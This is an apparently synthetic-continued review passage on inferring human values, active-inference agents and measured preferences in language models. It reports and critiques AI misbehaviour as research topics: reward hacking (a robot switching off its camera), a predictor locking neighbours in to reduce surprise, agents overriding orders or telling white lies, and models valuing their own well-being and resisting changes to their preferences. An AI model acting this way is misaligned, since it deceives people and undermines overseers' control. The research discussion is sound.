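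In the third experiment, participants had to say whether someone who had chosen doughnuts twice and the café once preferred the doughnuts or the café. The program gave the café a probability of 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of the 50 participants picked it. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would pick the café, but it suggests that many people don't simply count choices, since counting would favour the doughnuts by two to one.

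Here too, nobody could check the answers against what Alice really wanted. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for future work. Their program also makes a normative assumption. It defines Alice's preference as the total without discounting, so what she wants from a distance takes priority over what she wants at the door. Most people would probably agree with that priority when the choice is about doughnuts, but they might disagree when a man plans to spend the evening working and then decides to play with his children.

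### When the model of the person is wrong

A bias can even help an observer who models it correctly. Someone who was never tempted would walk past the doughnut shop and reveal very little about how much they like doughnuts. Beth's detour reveals that she prefers the café and that doughnuts tempt her. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a known form of irrationality can make it easier or harder to infer rewards.

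Assuming the wrong bias can lead to the wrong inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites theoretical results and simulations in which the inferred reward is very sensitive to errors in the model of behaviour. Practical systems have a related problem when they model people as copies of themselves. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that AI agents that learn by playing with other AI agents tend to do badly with people, especially on tasks that require cooperation.

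The same problem arises when people rate an AI's work, because they rate what they believe it did. Suppose that a robot cleans a woman's flat while she is in another room. After the first session, the floor is clean, she is sure that nothing broke, and she gives it a score of 4. During the second session she hears a crash. The floor is just as clean, but she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her vase is broken, and she gives a score of −1. If the robot knows what she believed,

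4 + 0.5 × (value of a broken vase) = −1

so a broken vase is worth −10 to her. If it wrongly assumes that she was certain the vase had broken, it gets −5 and will be half as careful as it should be. If she had never suspected any breakage, her scores would have told the robot nothing about the vase.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a general condition for avoiding this last problem. It calls a model of the person's beliefs complete if any two reward functions that would produce the same feedback also assign the same value to what really happens. If the model is both complete and correct, feedback is enough to determine what the person values.

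People's choices also change as they learn. Someone who has just moved to a town may eat at six restaurants in six days to find out which she likes. A method that treated those days as typical would infer that she likes all six equally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for dealing with human error assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, and it instead models someone who is still learning.

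*From Observation to Intervention* asks whether an observer can identify a bias from behaviour at all. One bias it discusses is a tendency to learn more from good news than from bad. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal, worth 1, half the time and a bad one, worth 0, the other half. After a good meal, a customer called Nora moves her estimate of the restaurant 30 per cent of the way towards 1, but after a bad one she moves it only 10 per cent of the way towards 0. Her estimate hovers around 0.75, where the two changes balance. Her friend Clare has no such bias and eats at a better restaurant, where three meals in four are good, so her estimate also hovers around 0.75. If both women choose restaurants by their estimates, an observer who sees only how often they go can't tell which is biased.

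An experiment could tell the two women apart. If a researcher arranged one good meal and one bad one for each woman, Nora's estimate would move by 0.075 in either direction. Clare's would move three times as far after the bad meal, because that meal was further from what she expected. Without such a test, an AI might make Nora's bias worse. *From Observation to Intervention* describes a loop in which a flattering AI confirms what a biased user already expects and so keeps her from finding out she is wrong.

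Interventions don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the observer in that result already knows how the person would respond to any intervention. The researcher can use the test to tell Nora from Clare only by assuming that both want good meals and learn in a particular way.

Another approach is to study people's errors in tasks where researchers know the rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes earlier studies that used people's behaviour in such tasks to estimate how reliably they choose, or what they wrongly believe about how the task works. For instance, a researcher could pay Ben to fetch particular cans. If he got 80 out of 100 right, that would be a reason to use 0.8 in the AI's calculation. But this assumes that he wants the payment and reads labels as carefully when he shops for himself.

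### Inferring values from other values

Even with a perfect model of Ben's mistakes, an AI could infer how he values only the outcomes his choices reflect. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting how people value other outcomes the value generalization problem, and he thinks it becomes more serious as AIs become more capable. A system that chooses songs needs to predict only someone's taste in music, but a much more powerful system might affect outcomes that nobody has faced.

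Music services predict taste from what similar listeners enjoy. De Font-Reaulx argues that this method won't work for very personal situations or unprecedented events, where there is little or nothing to compare. Yet people make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health.

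His solution is to extend Bayesian theory of mind so that an AI infers values from other values as well as from actions. Suppose Miriam would pay up to £12 for a vaccine she believes cuts her risk of flu by 6 percentage points. Avoiding the flu is then worth £12/0.06, or £200, to her. The AI can predict that she would pay up to £4 for a mask that cuts her risk by 2 points, even if she has never bought one. But if she instead believes the vaccine cuts her risk by 12 points, avoiding the flu is worth only £100 to her, and she would pay no more than £2 for the mask. A mistake about one of her beliefs therefore affects every value the AI infers from it.

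An ordinary utility function can't support this kind of inference. It records how much Miriam values being vaccinated and how much she values being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated for the sake of being free of flu. De Font-Reaulx suggests that AIs should represent values as a network of causes and effects, which would preserve that link.

He concludes that human values are much more predictable than many alignment researchers think. In particular, he expects a capable AI to work out easily that people don't want large-scale catastrophes, since these would destroy much else that they value. That seems right for the worst outcomes. His conclusion is less helpful when a new technology would make people healthier but less free, because the AI would then need to know how much each person values health and freedom for their own sake. His method can trace Miriam's interest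 in vaccines back to her dislike of being ill, but it still has to learn from somewhere that she dislikes being ill.

The method also assumes that people's values are connected by reasons. In Millidge's account, a keen cyclist can come to favour closing nuclear plants just because his friends talk about both causes. An AI that looked for a reason might infer that he sees nuclear power as an obstacle to cycling, and make false predictions as a result. De Font-Reaulx reports no experiment of his own. He supports his view with studies suggesting that the brain computes expected value, but these don't show how much of what a person values comes from reasoning about consequences. A direct test would be to infer a person's reasons from half of her choices, then check whether they predict the other half better than similar people's choices do.

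### Choices and endorsed values

Some choices are better evidence of endorsed values than others. Alice's choice to eat a doughnut shows what she wanted when she reached the shop, but Beth's choice to walk further to avoid the shop is better evidence because it shows which of her desires she doesn't want to act on. A laboratory could offer smokers the same kind of choice by letting them hand over their cigarettes for a week. If a smoker did so while craving a cigarette, that would be evidence that he doesn't endorse the craving.

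Experiments can also test whether a desire depends on a mistake. A researcher could recruit smokers who underestimate the risk to their health, as in de Font-Reaulx's example. The researcher would then give accurate information to a random half of them and compare how many in each half quit. This would work less well for addicts who already know the facts.

Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Beth might avoid doughnuts only because a colleague teases her about her weight. Asking her directly may not reveal a settled preference either. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites work suggesting that people sometimes form a preference while someone is asking them about it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values. If Beth gives different answers on different days, the researcher has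 to decide which conditions count as proper reflection. Even then, it is a philosophical question whether an AI should aim to satisfy her preferences at all.

Moral values are harder to study this way than tastes in food. Suppose that 100 people each roll a die in private and receive a prize if they report a six. About 17 should roll a six, but 40 say they did. If nobody who rolled a six denied it, about 23 of the other 83 lied. The researcher can't tell who lied. Some of the liars may see nothing wrong with a small lie for money, while others may value honesty and feel ashamed.

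## Agents built on predictive models: arguments and simulations

An AI that has correctly inferred what people want still needs a reason to act on it. Some researchers hope that an AI built like a predictive brain would have that reason, either because it would absorb human morals as it learned or because its designers could write care for people into its model. The support for this hope is mostly argument, since the simulations are few and very small.

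### Would a predictive AI absorb human morals?

The philosopher William Ratoff makes the most optimistic case in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (2021). Many people want developers to build only AIs that share human values, but nobody can guarantee that every developer will comply. Ratoff's argument would also cover AIs built by malicious developers.

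Ratoff's argument has two premises. The first is that any future generally intelligent AI will have a predictive-processing architecture, either because people will choose it, because it is the easiest to build, or because no other architecture can support general intelligence. The second is that an AI with this architecture will come to value humanity as an end and avoid doing harm, whatever motives it starts with. Ratoff concludes that such AIs would pose little threat.

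Beren Millidge replied in 2022, a year before he published his computational anatomy of values. He breaks the reasoning behind the moral premise into steps: a predictive agent learns and acts by reducing prediction errors; it would learn from human behaviour, which is mostly moral and includes no successful takeover of the world; and it would therefore behave much as humans do.

Millidge largely accepts this, and points out that it applies to any AI that simply imitates people. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people who find a wallet return it. If an AI predicts a return with probability q, the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what people do is

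0.7 × ln(q) + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.7. If the AI then acts as it predicts a person would, it returns seven wallets in ten and keeps three. Greater intelligence would only make it imitate people more accurately. The AI might notice a way to seize power, but it wouldn't do so, because people in its data don't do such things.

Millidge objects that hardly anyone would build this AI. People want a superintelligent machine to do things that humans cannot, and there are already plenty of average humans. Developers will therefore give their AI a goal, and nothing in predictive processing prevents this. The architecture specifies how an agent reduces errors, but not which errors it reduces. An agent that reduces the difference between predicted and received input will imitate, while one that reduces the difference between the state of the world and a preferred state will pursue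 whatever its designers preferred, since a prior preference can encode any utility function.

According to Millidge, Ratoff rejects the "Humean" view that goals and intelligence are separate. Millidge defends this separation, known in alignment as the orthogonality thesis, and calls it an unarguable piece of mathematics. This overstates the case, because the mathematics shows only that any goal can be combined with any method of pursuing it, not which goals a learning system is likely to end up with. But the mere possibility of such combinations is enough to refute a claim about every predictive AI, whatever its initial motives.

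### Which premise fails

Millidge thinks Ratoff is wrong about which AIs people will build, but Millidge's argument that imitators are useless is weak. A thousand copies of an ordinary bookkeeper who never slept would be very valuable, and developers have since built very useful systems by first training models to predict human text.

A deeper problem with the premise about morals is that learning people's morals need not change an AI's goals. Designers might give an AI a goal in the form of a fixed prediction, which evidence cannot revise, that their company's sales rise every month. If the AI watches people and learns that most of them refuse to cheat pensioners, it can better predict who would report it for cheating them, but its goal stays the same. Ratoff's conclusion therefore holds only for AIs that start without any fixed goals, and a malicious developer has no reason to build such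 an AI.

Even an AI that only predicts may not be safe once it can act. Alex Kiefer, a philosopher who works on predictive theories of the mind, describes one danger. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, notes that a powerful predictor could in theory take control of resources to make sure that it received only easily predictable input. Suppose that an AI predicts whether the residents of a street will go out each evening, and they go out 40 per cent of the time. Its average surprise is

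−0.4 × ln(0.4) − 0.6 × ln(0.6) = 0.67

An agent that acts to make its input predictable would reduce its surprise to zero if it locked its neighbours in. The imitator in the wallet example wouldn't do this, because it also predicts its own actions from what people do, and people rarely lock their neighbours in. So the safety that Millidge grants comes from imitation, and the first agent lacks it.

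### Four ways to give an agent a goal

If designers have to give a predictive agent its goal, they must also decide how to specify it. Torresan and colleagues tested four ways to do this on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right. It can see which square it is in, but it has to learn what its actions do. Each episode lasts five time steps, so the agent makes four moves. It has four options for each move, which gives 256 possible plans, and six of them reach the goal.

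A preference could be "hard", with nearly all the probability on one square, or "soft", with some on nearby squares too. It could also stay the same throughout or change at every step to mark out a route. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with a route | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
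| Soft, with a route | The agents learned more slowly and still failed occasionally later on |
| Soft, goal only | Success dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60 per cent of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, goal only | Much the same, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

The agents without a route were at the goal 15 per cent of the time with a soft preference and 14.2 per cent with a hard one. The goal is four moves away, so an agent can be there for at most one step in five, or 20 per cent of the time. The reported figures appear to be shares of all time steps. If they are, the agents succeeded in about 75 and 71 per cent of episodes, a small difference for groups of ten.

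The agents with a hard preference and a route did best because the designers had already given them a way to reach the goal. They learned less about their world because they settled on one path, whereas the agents without a route eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without a route might cope better if something blocked a path, but they didn't test this.

### Why the agents rated bad plans highly

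The agents without a route came to rate some failing plans above successful ones because of the risk term in expected free energy, which measures the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes.

Suppose that an agent gives the goal square a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. It knows a plan that works. For the first three moves the plan certainly puts it in a square other than the goal, and each of these has a risk of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61. The last move reaches the goal, with a risk of ln(1/0.92), or 0.08. Now suppose that the agent has hardly ever tried another plan and thinks that each move might leave it in any of the nine squares. The risk of each move is then

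(1/9) × ln(0.111/0.92) + (8/9) × ln(0.111/0.01) = 1.91

| Plan | Risk over four moves |
|---|---|
| Known to reach the goal | 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9 |
| Unknown | 4 × 1.91 = 7.6 |

The agent rates the unknown plan as better because a vague prediction is closer to its preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square. This error has less effect because the agent also scores plans by how well they fit its model and observations, which counts against vague plans. It then chooses the move with the most support across all 256 plans, so a single overrated plan doesn't determine the move. Specifying the preference as a route removes the problem, because the known plan then matches the preference at every step.

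Torresan and colleagues point out that the flaw can be useful because it pushes agents to try things they know little about. On a grid, this results in one failed episode, but an AI managing a hospital's medicines could do serious harm if it favoured a plan because it could not predict the plan's outcome.

They also conclude that specifying preferences amounts to the same task as designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. Designers who use active inference therefore still have to put human values into numbers. Nobody can list the right outcomes for each step of a person's life the way a designer can list the squares on the way to a corner of a grid.

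### Learning what someone else prefers

An AI could perhaps learn people's preferences instead. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that work out the structure of another agent's world model. In active inference, a model contains preferences as well as beliefs, so an AI that had learned a person's model would also have learned their preferences and could act to fulfil them.

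They define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that her own model gives to her data, meaning what she experiences. Harm is the same number with the opposite sign:

harm = −ln(probability of her experiences under her model)

People can expect things they don't want, which is a problem for this definition. Suppose Joan has cared for a sick husband for years and gives another bad night's sleep a probability of 0.95. If her model contained only such expectations, a bad night would count as a harm of 0.05 and a good night as a harm of 3.00, so an AI that minimised harm would keep her awake. A defender would say that her model also contains a preference for sleep that years of bad nights haven't revised. But then the AI has to separate her preferences from her expectations, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do this from behaviour alone.

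Da Costa and colleagues illustrate their approach with the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let a human come to harm. They write it as an expected free energy in which the only outcome that matters is another agent's harm:

score = distance between predicted and preferred harm + ambiguity about harm

The preferred distribution assigns high probability to little or no harm and low probability to serious harm. The ambiguity term gives the robot a reason to find out how people are doing, for instance by asking them.

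This formula has the same problem as in the example of the animal that wanted to be fed nine times in ten. Suppose that the robot's preferred distribution assigns a probability of 0.99 to no harm and 0.01 to serious harm, and that the robot can always tell which has happened. A plan that certainly hurts nobody has a risk of ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of serious harm has a risk of zero, so the robot chooses the more dangerous plan. Setting the preferred probability of serious harm to zero doesn't help, because every plan with any chance of serious harm then has infinite risk, and the robot can't pick the least dangerous of them. Ranking plans by expected log-preference would avoid the problem, as it did for the animal.

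Da Costa and colleagues expect these robots to be cautious, since the risk term steers them away from outcomes with a low preferred probability. The grid agents show that this caution depends on how much an agent knows. A robot that knew nothing about how a plan would affect people might rate it above a familiar plan that was certain to cause a small harm.

### Obedience without an order to obey

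Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless this conflicts with the First, and his Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Da Costa and colleagues give no equations for these laws, because they expect a robot to learn both from the First Law. It would notice that disobedience surprises people, which counts as harm, and that it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

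Under Asimov's laws, a robot obeys an order to switch itself off as long as nobody comes to harm. A robot that valued obedience only as a way to reduce harm would refuse if it predicted that switching off would leave people worse off. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might override explicit orders for a person's own good and might tell white lies. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand what benefits people. They also warn that a hostile agent could use the same understanding of others to manipulate them.

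The formula also leaves open how far ahead the robot should look and how it should weigh one person's harm against another's. The robot would adopt its estimate of the person's own planning horizon, so it might not protect a teenager from something he would care about only at forty. With several people, Da Costa and colleagues expect the longest horizon to prevail. For weighing harms, they offer equal and independent treatment as one possibility but say the choice is an ethical question outside their scope.

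Nobody has implemented any of this proposal. Da Costa and colleagues present it as a roadmap and say that agents able to represent others with different models still need to be developed. They point to AXIOM, a program that learns the structure of arcade games within 10,000 steps. AXIOM shows that an agent can discover objects and rules quickly, but learning how a ball bounces is much easier than learning what another player wants.

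They also mention simulations in which populations came to share one model and one set of preferences, possibly over evolutionary time. This might encourage Ratoff, but agents can converge on anything, and a population of AIs might converge with one another but not with people.

### Measuring agency in a maze

People can at least inspect an AI's beliefs and preferences if these are explicit numbers. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use this to characterise agency in AI systems. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, they count a system as an agent if its actions come from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and can be explained by them. An active-inference agent meets all three conditions by design.

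They borrow a method from psychiatry called computational phenotyping, in which researchers fit a model to a patient's choices and see which of the model's settings explain the symptoms. For AI, they propose measuring empowerment, the most information that an agent's next action could carry about its next observation. If each action leads to observations that no other action produces, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

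The example is a version of the T-shaped maze that Kuhn discussed, with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or look at the cue, and each arm is again a trap. This agent plans only one step ahead, so it looks at the cue only for the information.

| Situation | Actions with different results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, because left and right look equally uncertain | 1 bit |
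| Inside an arm | 1 | 0 bits |
| After looking at the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

The table shows that information can increase an agent's control, as Wilson and colleagues predicted. They also argue that only physical constraints can govern an agent with no empowerment, while governing one with high empowerment requires social or normative influence on its preferences.

The simulation doesn't support this. The agent in the trap has the same preferences and reasons the same way as the agent at the cue, so empowerment here describes the agent's situation, not what kind of agent it is. A prisoner in a locked cell has little control over what she sees next, but she can still respond to an argument. A lock can also hold someone who had many options the day before. The maze contains no governance controls, and Wilson and colleagues didn't test any deployed AI system.

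The measure also depends on the modeller's choices. In the standard software version of the maze, observations include the agent's position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. If the measure takes preferences into account, an agent that always wants the cheese has zero empowerment because it always makes the same choice, and a woman who would never cheat a customer counts as having less agency than one who might.

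The claim about explanation holds for the maze because Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand and know what every number represents. If a large system learned its own model, its numbers would not be labeled, so someone would first have to find out which ones represented preferences.

### From nine squares to people and large systems

A small simulation can refute a general claim. A single run on the nine squares is enough to disprove the claim that minimising expected free energy always makes an agent avoid bad plans. Researchers can also check every number in a small simulation, so they can see exactly why something happens.

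The simulations can't show how often the flaw would occur in a large system. Torresan and colleagues' agents scored all 256 possible plans. An agent that planned 20 moves ahead with the same four actions would have over a trillion plans to compare, so it would need shortcuts, which might remove the flaw or make it worse. Training more agents on the same grid would only make the results for this small program more precise.

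To learn about people, researchers would have to compare the simulation with human behaviour. They could teach volunteers a reliable route through a maze and pay them for each successful trip. If people resembled the grid agents, they would sometimes overrate a turning because they did not know where it led. Asking volunteers how likely each turning was to lead to the exit would help separate this mistake from ordinary curiosity. Even a close match would only show how people pursue a goal that someone else has set, not where their own goals come from.

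### Prompts borrowed from Buddhism

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose building AI around four principles from Buddhism. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own mental processes. Emptiness means treating every belief and goal as provisional, or in predictive terms, holding priors less rigidly. Non-duality means giving up a sharp boundary between self and other. Boundless care means concern for the suffering of all beings. They think active inference may eventually be the best way to build such a system.

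They tested something much simpler. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, 100 potentially harmful requests, either unchanged or with instructions based on the principles. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation (reflect on biases, then answer) | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
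| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

All the improvements were statistically significant except the one for emptiness. The difference between no instructions and all four principles was large, at 0.96 standard deviations.

However, the score measures more than safety. Harmfulness counted for only 20 per cent of it, while wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance together counted for 40 per cent. An answer that gained 38 points on those three criteria and none on the rest would score 15 points higher overall, enough to account for the whole difference. One of the published examples shows how this could happen. When a student asks for help with cheating in a test, the model without instructions declines in one sentence. The model told to show boundless care also declines but adds sympathy and study advice, which makes its answer kinder but no less likely to help the student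 cheat.

The instructions also told the model to show compassion, and the grader then gave marks for compassion. Several of them asked the model to think about possible harms, which could make its answers safer even without the Buddhist content. A better test would compare the Buddhist instructions with equally long plain ones that ask the model to consider who might get hurt, and would have people grade harmfulness separately.

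The experiment involved no active-inference agent, so it provides no evidence about that architecture. The principles may also conflict. An AI that held all its goals lightly would hold its care for people lightly too, and someone with a clever argument might talk it out of caring. Laukkonen and colleagues expect an AI that understood how beings depend on each other to care about them naturally. Ratoff also expects good values to follow from understanding, but people can understand a value without acting on it.

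### Does valuing require living hardware?

Kiefer thinks that none of these digital systems could value anything. Wilson and colleagues treat explicit beliefs and preferences as enough for intentional action, but Kiefer argues that what matters is how an agent's physics relates to its thinking.

He says that a living thing's actions begin in the random physical activity of its parts. The structure of the body and brain channels this activity, so that small-scale fluctuations grow into large-scale behaviour. He describes this as maximising entropy, roughly the variety of states a system passes through, under constraints that contain the system's knowledge. He attributes the drive to act to the entropy rather than to this knowledge.

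A digital computer has to keep such fluctuations out, because a program fails if they alter its code. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign made of burning letters. The message depends on the shape someone gave the letters, and any other light would display it just as well. Similarly, a program can run on any suitable machine, and the machine's own activity contributes nothing to what the program does. Kiefer concludes that digital agents can have something like knowledge but no desires.

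The argument assumes that the brain is an analogue computer. Even if it is, the step from fluctuations to desires is doubtful. Two robots could run the same program for deciding what to do, with one getting its random numbers from heat in its own circuits and the other reading them from a recording of the first robot's heat. If both stop to help a man who has fallen in the street, it is hard to see why only the first would care about him.

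Kiefer anticipates part of this objection. He says that random numbers from hardware would be only a first step, because physical variation affects the entire system in living things. But this doesn't explain why more physical variation should produce caring. A fire depends on its own fluctuations throughout, and Kiefer accepts that a fire is alive in a minimal sense. He also accepts that plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. If they are, deep alignment is very far from sharing a person's concern for honesty or for her children.

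Kiefer supports his view with two failings he expects in digital agents. One is reward hacking, in which an agent gets its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. Kiefer says such a robot has no possible grounds for doing otherwise. But the fault is in the reward. A robot whose goal was a clean room, and which used its world model to judge plans, would predict that switching off the camera leaves the room dirty. Living hardware doesn't prevent reward hacking either, since people can become addicted to direct brain stimulation, as Kiefer himself mentions.

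The other supposed failing is that a digital agent can't rewrite its most basic rules for reasons of its own, whereas living things can change even deep drives, as when a person loses an innate fear. But a person can change her goals even though she can't change the physical laws her neurons follow. A program could likewise change its goals while the machine's instructions stayed fixed.

Kiefer warns that when a digital system only appears to be an agent, people can't rely on its apparent values in new situations. Some computers already use noise in their hardware to represent uncertainty, though only on a small scale. If engineers could train such a computer and a digital one to behave equally well in familiar situations, they could test Kiefer's warning by comparing the two in unfamiliar ones. Kiefer reports no such experiment.

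If Kiefer is right, training can make a digital AI behave well but can't make it care. That might be enough for many purposes, just as a smoke alarm can protect a family without caring about them. But a powerful AI without desires can still cause a disaster. Kiefer thinks the most serious immediate risk comes from trusting systems that only seem to be coherent agents. He adds that if such systems replaced humanity, nothing would be left that valued anything.

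Building AI on living or lifelike hardware would not solve the problem either. Kiefer claims only that this kind of motivation is necessary for genuine alignment, and he says agreement on particular values also depends on culture and learning. He thinks a reflective agent with no deep compulsion towards any one course of action would resemble wise people. But such an agent would also have no deep compulsion to avoid hurting anyone. It might also have interests that conflict with people's, and Kiefer advises creating complex artificial life only very cautiously and for extremely good reasons.

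## Trained language models: whether learned value concepts guide behaviour

Researchers can use language models to test part of Millidge's account of values. These models learn mostly by predicting human text. If he is right, a model should acquire concepts such as honesty and fairness without anyone designing them in, but getting those concepts to guide its behaviour should be harder. Researchers can examine both claims more closely in a model than in a person, because they can run a model thousands of times, retrain it and alter its internal activity.

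### A predictor that acts

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe a language model as an unusual kind of active-inference agent. Text replaces sensory input, and training replaces perception, since it adjusts the model to reduce prediction error. Because people write about the world, a model that predicts their writing well must also represent the world. Some critics had called language models "stochastic parrots" that produce text without any such representation. Kulveit and colleagues count evidence against the critics as support for active inference, but anyone who thinks good predictions require a good model would have expected the same evidence.

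Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model to someone who overhears conversations that switch at random, every few minutes, to another year and other speakers. A listener who hears that a woman drew her sword and called for the death of heretics can't tell whether this is history, fantasy or a video game. Kulveit and colleagues think models present false information as fact partly because they learn to predict text with very little context. The same text contains people with very different values, including honest people, swindlers and murderers, and a good predictor has to know how each of them would talk.

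A model's outputs also change the world, because people follow its advice and post its text online. In 2023, however, those effects could influence learning only when developers trained a successor, about once a year. By contrast, Kulveit told Filan, when he moves his hand, what he sees changes immediately. Kulveit and colleagues expected this feedback loop to tighten as developers trained new models on the outputs of old ones, on conversations with users, or continuously on users' replies. They predicted that models would then become more self-aware and develop a drive to make the world match their predictions, even if no developer intended it.

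A language model could in principle make its input easier to predict, like the predictor that locked its neighbours in. It might post so much text with one spelling of a new word that a successor would hardly ever see the other. But this possibility doesn't by itself give a model a drive to do so. Ordinary training compares predictions with text that already exists, so it never favours a model for making later text more predictable. The drive would need training that lets a model's actions change its later input and strengthens whatever makes that input predictable.

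Since 2023, the loop between action and perception has partly closed. Models now use tools and choose their next step based on the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions a test in which models run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. The loop is fast, but it lasts for one task and need not change the model permanently. Reinforcement learning does make permanent changes in response to a model's actions, but it strengthens actions that earn reward, whether or not they make the input predictable. Today's agents therefore resemble active-inference agents more than the models of 2023 did, but they have not provided a test of the boldest prediction in *Predictive Minds*.

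### Consistent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They presented pairs in both orders and then fitted a utility to each outcome, in the form of a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The chance that a model chooses x over y is

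p(x over y) = Φ((mean of x − mean of y)/√(variance of x + variance of y))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with a probability of Φ(1), or 0.84.

The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

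Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own well-being mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models mostly assigned low utility to gaining power by force, but they also assigned low utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AIs.

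Consistency alone doesn't establish this. A program that ranked outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sounded would also have no cycles in its preferences. Developers had also trained assistants such as GPT-4o to give approved answers, so we can't tell from their choices which preferences training on prediction alone would produce. Larger models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training text is the cause. That would fit Millidge's account, but they didn't test it by varying the text.

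Later studies found limits to the consistency. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' choices were coherent about economic content but also varied with economically irrelevant features. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that utility functions don't faithfully summarise models' numerical judgements about what a person would pay. If a model estimates that a woman would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would pay £10 to swap the clock for the lamp. If it estimates £4 instead, no single utility function reproduces all three answers.

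Both findings can be true, because a model that outputs £4 still ranks the lamp above the clock. Its ranking can be free of cycles even though its numbers are inconsistent. This matters for value learning because an AI that weighs a large benefit to one person against a small harm to another needs consistent magnitudes as well as a ranking.

### Preferences that don't improve the work

A preference can also be consistent but have little influence outside the questions used to measure it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models. The fitted utilities again predicted choices well, averaging 94.4 per cent accuracy on choices not used for fitting.

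They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations as entries in a competition. The prompt stated that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for one it had ranked low. Three language models judged 8,400 of these pairs without seeing the promised outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

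| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so a small effect is possible, but not one close to the effect of a plea. The models had room to improve.

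Developers may have trained the models to do equally good work whatever the stakes, just as good workers don't write worse reports for causes they care less about. But the models did write worse entries for harmful outcomes, which Zhou and Ackerman chose because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. Developers' training may therefore affect conduct where a model's ranking of outcomes doesn't. The harmful wording could also have disrupted the writing directly, as a milder form of refusal.

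Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Advice about donations is much closer to a choice between outcomes than the quality of a translation is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts to give models particular priorities and had them play games whose outcomes depended on other players. Preferences inferred from direct questions did not consistently account for how the models played. Someone who wants to know how an AI will act as a negotiator should therefore watch it negotiate rather than rely on its answers to a questionnaire.

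### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic researchers Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use of Claude, starting with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement as well as facts. Claude models listed the values in each conversation, defining a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a response. For instance, if a user complains about his job and Claude suggests ways to reshape it, the list might include "personal agency".

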